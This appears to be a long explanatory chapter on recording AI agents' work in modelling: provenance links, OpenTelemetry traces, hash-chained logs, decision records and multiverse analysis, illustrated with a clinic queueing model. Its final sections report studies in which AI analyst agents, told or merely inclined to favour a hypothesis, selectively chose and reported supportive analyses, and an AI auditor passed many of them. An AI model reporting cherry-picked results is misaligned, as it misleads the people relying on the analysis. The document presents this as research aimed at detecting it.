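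In the clinic example, the name `visits.csv` reliably links the cleaning to any later command that contains it. Matching on the number 10 is unreliable because 10 patients arrive per hour and the average visit lasts 10 minutes. Software that matches values could therefore link the arrival rate in the code to the average visit length in the data. Reviewers can check such a link if they know it is only a candidate.

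Wu and colleagues tried the prototype on a physics problem where the agent had to calculate a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed that several constants fed into one intermediate quantity, which the agent then used in two separate energy calculations. These related calls could be far apart in the log. The prototype can also merge the graphs from several runs of the same task. In a genetics example, the best-scoring run went directly from the data to the result, while two lower-scoring runs contained detours.

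Nobody yet knows how accurate the reconstructed links are. Wu and colleagues say that the field has no benchmarks with known correct dependencies. They also say they have not properly tuned the weights for matching steps across runs, or assessed very long logs or large collections. They annotated 234 links in 10 logs by hand and call the first results promising, but give no accuracy figure. A team that controls its scaffold should therefore record the links during the run, and reconstruct them for logs that already exist.

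### Common formats and code repositories

Each scaffold can name its fields differently, which makes logs hard to compare or move between tools. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data on running software, is developing common names for AI agents. It records each operation as a span, which is timed and linked to its parent span, and the spans of one run form a trace. The span for a tool call is named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. Other spans describe the agent as a whole, with fields for its ID and version, the conversation, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the language model's output varies.

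These fields cover the upper half of the clinic's table, but by default they leave out much of the rest. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the arguments and results of a tool call are optional fields that the user has to switch on. With the default settings, the span for entry 3 would show that a shell command ran and ended without an error, but not the number of nurses or the 23-minute result. The specification for tool calls also has no fields for file hashes or approvals, so a team that builds models with agents has to add those itself, as well as switch on the optional fields.

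The field names in OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that on 21 August the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. A log should therefore state which version of the conventions it follows.

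Companies are adopting OpenTelemetry for agents. In October, Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers export traces of Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools they already use, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which agents write the code that makes other agent frameworks emit traces. A separate tool checks the traces against the GenAI semantic conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the finished change.

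Most model code is also stored in Git, a version-control system that saves each set of changes as a commit. A commit records its author, its time and the changed lines, but normally contains no prompts or tool calls. A few tools now store the agent's session alongside the commit. In early 2026, the company Entire released an open-source tool that saves the session on a separate branch of the repository. Git AI, another open-source tool, uses Git's built-in notes to link lines of code to the agent that wrote them.

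This helps the modeller who inherits the clinic model, because the history comes with the code. It is less complete than a log, since the agent may do a lot of work that is never committed. It also means that anyone with a copy of the repository may have the session, including any patient records the agent printed.

### How much reasoning text the log can hold

A scaffold can log reasoning text only if the provider returns it. In 2025, OpenAI withheld the full text from developers who used its reasoning models. It offered a summary on request, and an encrypted version that developers could not read but could send back to continue a conversation. Google's Gemini models also returned summaries. Anthropic returned the full text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text from the Claude 4 models. DeepSeek returned the full text from its R1 model, and anyone who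 runs an open-weight model on their own computers can keep everything it generates.

Providers change these arrangements from one model to the next, and some settings return no reasoning text. Each log entry should therefore state whether the scaffold received the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. Without that label, a reader could easily mistake a two-line summary for everything the language model generated.

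A summary is most likely to leave out the details that a reviewer of a model would want. If the clinic's language model generated three paragraphs comparing fixed and exponential visit lengths, including a remark that the choice could change the hiring decision, the summary might be only "selected a distribution for visit lengths". The validator can't read the encrypted block, because only the provider can decode it. Greptime notes that version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added reasoning token counts, so a trace can at least show how much text is missing. Even the full text may not give the real reason for a choice.

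### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who holds a log in an ordinary file can edit it. A hash chain makes many edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. In practice, H is a function such as SHA-256, which processes every character of the entry and returns a 256-bit code. A toy version of the chain starts from 0 and represents each clinic entry by the number in its result (48 weeks, 96 lines and 23 minutes). To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits.

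| Log | Hash after entry 1 | Hash after entry 2 | Hash after entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 32 | 47 |
| Entry 1 changed to 52 weeks | 52 | 60 | 43 |
| Entry 2 deleted | 48 | – | 59 |
| Entry 3 deleted | 48 | 32 | – |

Suppose someone wants to hide the four missing weeks and changes entry 1 to 52. The validator recalculates the chain and gets 52, 60 and 43, but the stored hashes are 48, 32 and 47. The mismatch begins at the changed entry. Deleting entry 2 also gives a wrong final hash. The toy function has only 100 possible values, so a forger could quickly find a different entry with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

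The last row of the table shows that if someone removes entry 3 along with its hash, the remaining chain of 48 and 32 is still valid. A person who can rewrite the whole log can also change entry 1 and replace all the stored hashes with 52, 60 and 43. To detect either change, the validator needs an anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where the holder of the log can't change it. Here, an email to the validator with "three entries, 47" would be enough. An anchor covers only the entries logged before it was sent, so the scaffold should send one at the end of every run, and more often during long runs.

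An anchor can't reveal events that never entered the log or entries that were wrong from the beginning. If the agent ran a test with fixed visit lengths through a tool that the scaffold didn't monitor, the chain of the other entries is still intact. The validator can look for missing events in records that someone else holds, for example by comparing the number of language-model calls in the log with the provider's bill or a gateway's record.

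The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes the ideal as an unchangeable record in tamper-evident logs. Existing systems for agents seem to fall well short of this. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or signatures in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. Among everyday tools, Git is a partial exception because each commit's ID is a hash that covers the previous commit's ID. This makes a repository's history a hash chain, although the chain still needs an anchor.

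### Replaying a run and running it again

A stored log lets a reviewer replay the run. Software shows each logged message, tool call and result in order, without contacting the language model. A replay always gives the same outcome because it repeats what the scaffold stored. In a rerun, by contrast, the agent starts over from the original request and may make different choices.

A third option, often the most useful for the clinic's validator, is to take the agent's decisions from the log but actually run the tool calls. If she runs `sim.py` on the stored `visits.csv` with seed 7 and gets a file with the hash e730, she has confirmed that this code and these data produce the 23 minutes. If the hash differs, she should compare the waits themselves, since a newer version of a software library might just have rounded the eighth decimal place differently.

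A rerun may differ from the original for several reasons. Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones. Some providers accept a seed to control this, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Even without this randomness, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. One different token early on may lead the agent to choose a different distribution for the visit lengths. The provider may also have replaced the language model, or a website the agent consulted may have changed.

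Scientists often distribute their programs in containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs, but a container isn't enough to reproduce an agent's run. Alnasir points out that it doesn't identify the weights of a learned model, the random seed, the decisions made during the run or the hardware. It also can't guarantee identical arithmetic on graphics processors. Failing to reproduce the run is therefore weak evidence that the original log is false, and reproducing it doesn't show that the model is right.

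A reviewer can also use stored runs to experiment on the agent. She can restore the run as it was after entry 1, put the four missing weeks back into `visits.csv` and let the agent continue, to see whether it still writes the same simulation. Because reruns vary even when nothing is changed, she needs several continuations with the change and several without. She must also restore the conversation and the files from the same moment. Alnasir warns that if a simulation and the learning model it runs alongside come from different checkpoints, the program may run without errors but no longer correspond to the original work.

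### Storage, secrets and personal data

The log of one small model is not large, but a scaffold can make it large by storing the same messages repeatedly. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the scaffold generally resends the whole conversation each time. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens and the scaffold logs the full input every time, it stores *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or 1,275,000 tokens for 50 calls that add 1,000 tokens each. If the scaffold stores each message once and refers to it by its hash afterwards, the total is 50,000.

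Keeping full records is expensive for large projects. The Alan Turing Institute warns that comprehensive records of model development can reach terabytes once they include experiment outputs and every version of the data, and that analysing them takes time and expertise. Snowflake, which sells storage for such records, says teams often keep only a sample to save money, then find gaps when they investigate a problem.

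Keeping only a sample of log entries is reasonable for estimating how fast a website responds, but not for recording a model's history, because a missing entry could be the one in which the agent dropped four weeks of data. The clinic would do better to save money by deleting bulky files it can reproduce, such as `waits.csv`, and keeping their hashes along with the code, data and seed. It should keep everything else for as long as anyone relies on the model, or longer where the law requires.

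Passwords and access keys can also end up in logs through a command, a settings file or an error message. The scaffold can search each entry for them and replace them with a label, but it must do this before it computes the entry's hash, because a later change would break the hash chain. Such searches miss keys in unusual formats. It is safer for the scaffold to insert the key when the tool runs, so that the agent never has it.

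The clinic's appointment book contains names and perhaps reasons for visits, and a single command that prints the first ten rows would copy those details into the log. OpenTelemetry's specification advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. Developers who need the content can put it directly into the spans, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. The specification recommends the second option for systems in regular use where volume or sensitive data is a concern.

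The clinic needs the second arrangement, in which patient data stay in a restricted folder and the log contains only a reference and a hash. The validator can then check the order of the steps and the hash chain without reading any patient's name. If the clinic has to erase a patient's data, it can delete them from the folder without breaking the chain, but nobody will be able to replay in full the steps that used them.

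A hash does not always hide the content it was computed from. If the content is only a date of birth, anyone with the hash can hash every possible date and look for the match. The scaffold can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it and keeping that number in the restricted folder.

Removing the names may not be enough either. Alnasir notes that rules for sensitive data can overlook intermediate files if they cover only the original input and the final output. `visits.csv` is an intermediate file with no names, but in a small town, a 50-minute visit at 8 a.m. on a particular Tuesday could identify the patient.

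## Writing down modelling choices as they are made

One of the 96 lines that the clinic's agent saved in `sim.py` draws each visit length from an exponential distribution. A validator can trace that line through the log, but the log doesn't show that the agent could have written a different one. She will notice this only if she knows that modellers often use other distributions for visit lengths, such as the lognormal, where most values are moderate and a few are very long. To a manager who doesn't know this, the exponential distribution looks like a fact about the clinic, like the number of nurses.

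*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) uses the term Decision Shadow for the alternatives, constraints and reasons that are lost when a programmer or an agent saves only the changed code. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines the choices involved more exactly. Under its definition, code contains an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but produce different behaviour for some permitted input. The assumption of exponential visits meets all three conditions, because the manager told the agent only the average.

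Even short programs contain several such assumptions. Wu collected 180 programs that a language model had written from ambiguous requests, and they averaged about 11 lines and 3.8 implicit assumptions each. GPT-4o compiled the list of assumptions, and two developers who checked 111 of them agreed that 110 were genuine. At the same rate, the clinic's 96 lines would contain about 34, although longer programs may be less dense. Most of these would be trivial, such as whether a function returns an empty list or an error when it finds nothing, so somebody has to pick out the few that could change the hiring decision.

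### From architecture decisions to decision logs

Michael Nygard coined the term "architecture decision record" in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a one- or two-page text file, stored with the code, about a single decision that matters to the program's structure. It has a title and sections for the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including unwelcome ones. If the team later changes the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

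Nygard worried about people who join a project and find a decision they don't understand. They can accept it blindly, even though circumstances may have changed, or reverse it blindly and perhaps break something. An analyst who inherits the clinic model has the same problem with the exponential distribution. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, advises keeping each record to about a page and suggests such records could be useful outside software architecture too.

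Osmani's *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) describes having the agent write the records. The developer adds a file such as `fyi.md` to the project and instructs the agent to keep "a log of what, why and how you did what you did". This takes almost no effort, and Osmani reports that it is very useful in practice, but he gives no measurements. He warns developers to check the log regularly because they are responsible for its accuracy.

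This instruction doesn't mention alternatives, so an agent could comply by summarising the code and adding a plausible reason to each item. Fixed fields make omissions easier to see, because a reader will notice an empty "evidence" field. Stetsenko proposes fields for rejected options, how easily someone could undo the choice and what the author did not test. These would go in the commit message and so stay attached to the change they describe. Nobody has yet tested whether this helps. Wu's records also list the lines of code that each assumption governs and rate the assumption's severity.

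Agents can save people much of the writing. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, list documenting assumptions as a routine step that language models can speed up while a modeller challenges the premises. Similarly, the software architects in the focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) used AI to generate decision records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons behind the decisions.

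### A decision record for the clinic

The record of a modelling choice should give the question, the option taken, the options rejected, the stated reason, the evidence, the expected effect on the result, who may reverse the choice, and the code it governs. The agent could have written the following record just before it created `sim.py`.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | Record 3, by the AI agent in run 12. Proposed; no person has accepted it yet |
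| Question | How much do visit lengths vary around their 10-minute average, and in what pattern? |
| Option taken | Exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes |
| Options rejected | Lognormal distribution with the mean and spread of the visits in `visits.csv`; fixed visits of 10 minutes |
| Stated reason | The request gives only an average, and the exponential distribution needs nothing else. Textbook queue models often use it |
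| Evidence | None from this clinic. The agent has not compared the distribution with `visits.csv` |
| Expected effect on the result | Could reverse the advice. The mean wait is about 23 minutes with exponential visits, but about 14 with lognormal visits if their standard deviation is 5 minutes. The clinic hires above 20 |
| Who may reverse it | The clinic manager, or an analyst she names |
| Code it governs | `sim.py`, line 31 |

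The stated reason and the evidence have separate fields because a choice can have a reasonable explanation but no support. Here the explanation is reasonable, but the evidence field shows that nobody has looked at the clinic's own data. Without the field on who may reverse the choice, a later agent asked to "tidy up the simulation" might replace the distribution without telling anyone.

The agent can estimate the effect without running the simulation, using a standard approximation for queues with random arrivals:

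mean wait ≈ (1 + c²) / 2 × 22.7 minutes

Here *c* is the standard deviation of the visit lengths divided by their mean. The wait of 22.7 minutes assumes exponential visit lengths, so *c* is 1. If all visits are the same length, *c* is 0 and the wait halves to about 11 minutes. If visit lengths are lognormal with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, *c* is 0.5 and the wait is about 14 minutes. The wait reaches the 20-minute limit when *c* is about 0.87, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.7 minutes.

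The manager therefore only needs to know whether the standard deviation of her clinic's visit lengths is above or below 8.7 minutes, which anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate from `visits.csv`. Under the formula, lognormal visits with a standard deviation of 10 minutes would also give roughly the same wait as exponential ones, so the distribution's spread seems to matter more than its type.

If an analyst finds that the standard deviation is 5 minutes, she should mark record 3 as superseded, leave the rest of it unchanged, and write a new record that adopts the lognormal distribution and cites her calculation. She then has to decide what to do about a 90-minute visit that might be a typing error. The exponential distribution needed only an average, but the lognormal also needs a spread, which that one visit could change a lot. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted,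 Paths Obscured*, call this a procedural dependency, meaning that a decision exists only because of an earlier choice. The new record should point to the decision about the 90-minute visit, so that a later reader who goes back to the exponential distribution knows that decision no longer matters.

### When to write the record

An agent can raise a modelling choice with a person before writing any code, record the choice when it decides, or extract it from the code afterwards.

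Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tested an agent that first asks the programmer yes/no questions about the design, five at a time, with an argument for each answer. The answers go into a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit, and the agent writes a set of tests for each decision. Fourteen programmers spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that used the same language model.

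With Aporia, the programmers made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions as with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall. They then described their program's behaviour without looking at the code. On average, 4.7 per cent of the behaviours they described after using Aporia contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 per cent after using Claude Code. They also left out fewer behaviours with Aporia (1.7 on average, compared with 2.6), but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

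Several participants found some of Aporia's questions irrelevant, and one called some "too detailed" and others "too obvious". Every question takes a person's time, and the agent can ask only about choices it foresees. The clinic's agent could easily ask in advance which weeks count as normal, but it won't find the 90-minute visit until it opens the data.

An agent can record a modelling choice as it makes it without interrupting anyone. Stetsenko argues that the agent already has the necessary context at that point, so most of the work is in reviewing the records. But the agent has to recognise that it is making a choice. It probably will if it weighs two distributions in its reasoning text, but it may not if it writes the exponential distribution out of habit. Reviewers would particularly want to know about such habits.

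The agent may also rationalise, which means giving a respectable reason that played no part in the choice. Recording the reason before seeing any results offers some protection. If the agent saves record 3 as a file, the scaffold logs the time, and a validator can confirm that the record existed before the first simulation ran. The agent then can't have written the reason to suit the simulated wait. The agent should also write down the option and its reason before estimating the effect, so that the estimate can't influence the stated reason. Separate tests are still needed to establish whether the stated reason is the real one, because the timing can't show this.

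Software can also extract assumptions from a finished model, even if the agent that built it kept no records. Wu's software gives a language model the original request and the code, and asks it to list every assumption, meaning a choice that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. Wu scored the lists with F1, which penalises both missed and false assumptions and is 1 for a perfect list. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 when it only had to find an assumption of the right category, and 0.66 when it had to identify the same decision as the reference list. Software that read only the code's comments found 18 per cent of the assumptions, even by the easier standard. The best method for linking assumptions to lines of code found the right lines for 64 per cent of the 109 assumptions whose locations people had checked.

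Wu's records include a field for why the language model made each choice, but a model fills it in after reading the finished code, so the recorded reason is only a guess. Extracting choices from finished code is therefore much better suited to identifying them than to explaining them.

The reasons for choices are hard to recover from human projects too. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read the messages, discussions and comments around 63 code changes in five Java projects. They found the goal of 61 changes and the need behind 34, but rejected alternatives for only nine. None of those alternatives appeared in a commit message. Their extraction tool found 93 per cent of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it selected were relevant.

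Agents can also draft decision records from conversations. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) used several agents to do this with the transcripts of five project meetings, and captured most of the decisions that experts had identified. The same approach might work on a long chat between the clinic manager and her agent, but it would miss every choice that neither of them mentioned.

People also have to reconstruct their reasons if they wait. Liu and colleagues interviewed nine researchers about choices in their published analyses, and list as a limitation that every account came after the fact. A third of the reasons appealed to earlier work or standard practice, and a quarter to method. But 12 per cent cited limited expertise, and 7 per cent cited what would be easier to communicate. A researcher who writes the record months later could easily replace "I didn't know how to do the other one"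 with a reason based on statistical validity.

| When | Cost | Coverage | Risk of rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding | A person's time for every question | Choices the agent can foresee | Low if the person gives their own reason, higher if they accept the agent's argument |
| At the moment of choice | A little extra text, then review | Choices the agent recognises as choices | Moderate, but the log can show that the record came before the result |
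| Afterwards, from the code | Computing, then review of false findings | Choices in the final code, but not abandoned ones | High for the reasons, low for the choices themselves |

The clinic can combine these methods. The agent should ask first about anything only the manager can settle, such as which weeks count as normal, and record its other important choices as it makes them. At the end, a different language model can extract the choices from the code, and somebody can compare that list with the records. Any important choice missing from the records needs a new record, marked as late, with the reason left blank unless someone can support it.

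### How much the reports leave out

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement so far of the gap between code and text. It used language models to extract decisions from 223 statistical analyses of the same data, all addressing whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 204 of the analyses for an earlier study. Their instructions ranged from neutral ones to ones asking for as much support as possible for the hypothesis. Human research teams had produced the other 19. Another 12 human teams had taken part but had not deposited a script, so *ForkSCOPE* had no code of theirs to examine.

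ForkSCOPE first uses a language model to assign each line of a script to a decision or to a category of non-decision lines, such as file reading, chart drawing or comments. Balaji and colleagues call the two groups "exons" and "introns", terms borrowed from genetics. If the model leaves any line unassigned, the software rejects the division and prompts the model again. The model also divides each report into claims and other text, and a single sentence can contain several claims.

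The model then links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no such claim is silent. If a claim differs from what the code does, ForkSCOPE labels the pair a misalignment. In the clinic's case, the line that draws visit lengths at random would be a decision, and the line that loads the random-number library would not. If the report said that visits had a fixed length, that claim and the line that draws visit lengths would be a misalignment.

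This process yielded 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis. To compare them, ForkSCOPE merges differently worded descriptions of the same action into one option. It then puts two options in the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. An exponential and a lognormal distribution for the main simulation would belong to the same fork, whereas a lognormal distribution and the removal of four weeks of data would belong to different forks. The 223 analyses contained 777 options in 317 forks.

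Balaji and colleagues also tested what share of the decisions in the code could be identified from the prose alone. This share, called recall, was about 0.64 for the AI reports and 0.53 for the human ones. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92 per cent of the time for AI reports and 85 per cent for human ones. Yet the reports left only 7 to 9 per cent of decisions unmentioned.

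These figures seem to conflict, because a recall of 0.64 means that 36 per cent of the AI agents' decisions were missing from the prose. Balaji and colleagues don't reconcile them, but the two measurements involve different tasks. To measure recall, the language model has to identify each decision from the prose alone. To count silent decisions, it already has the decision from the code and looks for any claim that refers to it. A sentence such as "we adjusted for player characteristics" could be linked to a line of code that adjusts for age, position and league, even though nobody could work out those three variables from the sentence.

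If that explanation is right, more than a quarter of the AI agents' decisions left some trace in the report, but too little to identify them (extraction errors may also account for some of the gap). Recall is therefore the more relevant figure for someone who has only the report. For example, the clinic's report might say that "visits average 10 minutes", which refers to the line with the exponential distribution. A generous reader would not count the choice as silent, but the manager still wouldn't know about the distribution.

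The silent-decision rate depends heavily on how generous the model reading the analyses is. It roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched that model from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they have not established which rate is closer to the truth. The comparison with humans is also weak because it rests on 19 scripts. All the figures come from one data set, and one language model wrote all the AI analyses. These figures are good evidence that reports can omit many decisions, but the clinic could not apply the rates to a queueing simulation.

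The inventory of forks is more consistent where many analyses overlap. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the process from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same. Rarer forks varied, and grouping the same options repeatedly gave totals from about 281 to 317 forks. The whole exercise cost $804, or less than $4 per analysis.

### Common choices and important ones

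Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options exceeds 1.5. Seventeen of the 317 forks were pivotal. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the options. An even split between two options gives 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives about 1.2.

This definition is broader than it sounds, because it counts "never reached this fork" as an option. If half the analyses reach a fork and all of those choose the same option, the effective number is still 2. Eighteen forks met the first condition, and 17 of them also met the second. Calling a fork "pivotal" therefore mostly means that the question came up often, and does not establish that the answer mattered.

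Balaji and colleagues separately examined how the choices related to results. In analyses left out of the fitting, the 17 pivotal forks accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only about 3 per cent of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. These are associations, since nobody assigned the choices at random. Some rare choices were also associated with different results. For example, Balaji and colleagues list dropping a certain sensitive variable as consequential, although only 22 of the 223 analyses did so.

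A team should therefore record more than the choices modellers most often disagree about. It also needs more than a fixed checklist. An earlier study of the same AI analyses used a list of decision points drawn up by its researchers, and 60 per cent of the most frequently reached decision points in ForkSCOPE had no counterpart on that list.

A better rule is for the agent to write a full record when the request leaves a choice open, another option is defensible, and switching to it could change the decision the model supports. If the agent can't easily estimate the effect of switching, it should assume that the decision could change. For other choices that affect the result, a line in a list of assumptions is enough. In the clinic example, the rule covers the spread of visit lengths and probably the agent's choice to exclude four weeks of the appointment book.

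The agent has to apply the rule to combinations of choices as well. Suppose restoring the four weeks raises the arrival rate by 5 per cent. With exponential visits, the mean wait grows from about 23 to 33 minutes. The clinic hires either way, so the missing weeks look harmless. But with lognormal visits and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the same change raises the wait from about 14 minutes to just over 20 and reverses the advice. So when the analyst supersedes record 3, the agent should re-estimate the effects of the other choices, including those it considered too minor to record.

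## Reporting discarded runs and alternative choices

The clinic's agent might build four queueing models, check the mean wait in each and deliver only the one it prefers. Even if the code, decision records and report all described that model accurately, the manager would not know that the other three led to different advice.

Researchers call it p-hacking when an analyst deliberately tries analyses until one gives the desired result and reports only that one. Selective reporting can also happen without bad intent. An analyst who gets an odd result may look for a problem in the data, find one and fix it, but miss the same problem when the result looks right.

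The number of attempts matters because some succeed by luck. Many fields accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, so a single test of a nonexistent effect passes 5 per cent of the time. With *n* independent tests of nonexistent effects, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for 10 tests and over 99 per cent for 100. Tests on the same data overlap, so the true probability is usually lower, but a reader can't estimate it without knowing *n*.

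Simulations have a similar problem because they use random numbers. The same simulated day at the clinic might have a mean wait of 8 minutes with one seed and 30 minutes with another, so an agent that tried 20 seeds and reported only one could support either decision.

People can do all of this too, but much more slowly. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that an agent needed roughly 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit about 100 statistical models to a data set and choose one to report.

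### Four versions of the clinic model

The earlier estimates for exponential and lognormal visits came from the Allen–Cunneen approximation, with the mean visit length fixed at 10 minutes. In full, for two nurses and patients who arrive at random, it is:

mean wait ≈ (1 + c²) / 2 × s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

As before, *c* is the spread of visit lengths relative to their mean. The mean visit length is *s*, and ρ is the share of time each nurse is busy. Each nurse sees 5 of the 10 patients who arrive per hour, so with 10-minute visits she is busy 50 minutes of every hour and ρ is 0.83.

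Now suppose that one visit in ten was also used to train a student nurse. Those visits averaged 19 minutes and the others 9. The manager hasn't decided whether to take students next year, so an analyst could reasonably include or exclude the training visits. Excluding them cuts *s* to 9 minutes and ρ to 0.75. The table assumes that 10 patients still arrive per hour and, for simplicity, that *c* stays the same.

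| Visits used | Exponential visit lengths (c = 1) | Lognormal visit lengths (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All visits (mean 10 minutes) | 22.7 minutes: hire | 14.2 minutes: do not hire |
| Training visits excluded (mean 9 minutes) | 11.6 minutes: do not hire | 7.2 minutes: do not hire |

Only one of the four versions supports hiring, and it is the one the agent built by default. There is no reason to assume that the four versions are equally plausible, so this share can't be read as a 25 per cent chance that the clinic needs a third nurse. The share also depends on which choices the table includes. If the agent also varies its decision to leave out four weeks of the appointment book, there are eight versions. Restoring those weeks raises arrivals by 5 per cent and lengthens the four waits to 32.7, 20.4, 14.7 and 9.2 minutes. Two of these four new versions support hiring, which brings the total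 to three of eight.

Those three all include the training visits, which is more useful for the manager to know. If she decides not to take students next year, none of the eight versions supports a third nurse, and she doesn't need to settle the other two questions. She could not have learned this from a complete record of the 22.7-minute model alone.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

A multiverse analysis runs the reasonable alternatives and reports all the results, as the clinic's table does. Another way to find the alternatives is to give many analysts the same data and question. In the best-known study of this kind, on football referees and red cards, 20 of the 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias against players with darker skin. Such studies are rare because they take months or years to organise.

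Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents and added two data sets to the football data. One came from a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers take to finish tasks. The other came from American election surveys and was used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree just because they had estimated different quantities. The agents chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to fit.

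The agents ran on four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent also had one of five personas, which Bertran and colleagues set through its instructions:

- neutral
- sceptical, with the suspicion that the hypothesis was probably false
- convinced that the hypothesis was true
- confirmation-seeking, with orders to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis that was still defensible
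- strongly confirmation-seeking, with further orders to maximise the evidence by any means and keep quiet about the purpose of the exercise

This produced 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor checked the full transcript of each run for problems such as invented results or a missing margin of error, and 67 per cent passed.

Even among runs that passed the audit, agents with identical data reached opposite conclusions. In the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher for the most confirmation-seeking persona than for the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't specify whether these gaps cover all runs or only those that passed, but they report that the audit narrowed the differences between personas without eliminating them.

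Most of the gap seems to come from the instruction to find support by any means. The sceptical and convinced personas produced only modestly different results, although they held opposite expectations. Few clinic managers would give an agent that instruction, so 66 points is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. But a manager who keeps sending the agent back until the simulation justifies a third nurse is doing the same search by hand. Bertran and colleagues expect such repeated encouragement to steer results too, although they tested only fixed instructions.

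The auditor rejected 21 to 23 per cent of the runs with the neutral, sceptical and convinced personas, and 53 and 57 per cent of those with the two confirmation-seeking ones. It was therefore fairly good at noticing aggressive searches, but it still passed more than four in ten of them. (It also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did some of the analysts, so it may have been lenient towards them.)

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the exact prompts, just as they would code and data. They should also report the spread of results from alternative analyses, for example as a specification curve, a chart that orders all the estimates by size and lists the choices behind each one underneath. Publishing the prompt takes almost no effort, and it would let readers see whether the clinic manager asked "do we need a third nurse?" or "make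 the case for a third nurse".

They also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them decide whatever it didn't specify. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had mattered little. The clinic could run the same test by giving its specification to several new agents and comparing the resulting waits. If the waits differ widely, the specification probably leaves out something important.

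### Whether a stated belief is enough

Two later experiments with newer language models gave conflicting results on whether an agent needs to be told to search. Miao and colleagues gave agents only a belief, stated in one short paragraph, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten models and examined the results. After the last round, it chose one of the 100 models to report.

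Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' results was 72 per cent as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any real link between immigration and attitudes.

Because the scaffold logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose. The two groups had almost the same results in the first round, then drifted apart as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. The agents' final choices widened the gap. For example, agents could measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country, which tends to produce negative estimates, or by the number arriving each year, which tends to produce positive ones. They preferred the measure that suited their belief.

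An AI reviewer passed 86 per cent of the 160 reported analyses, working from summaries about as detailed as a published paper. Human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three experts on each. In 31 of the 40, at least two of the three found no major error. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, but there may have been few errors to find, since each analysis was reasonable by itself.

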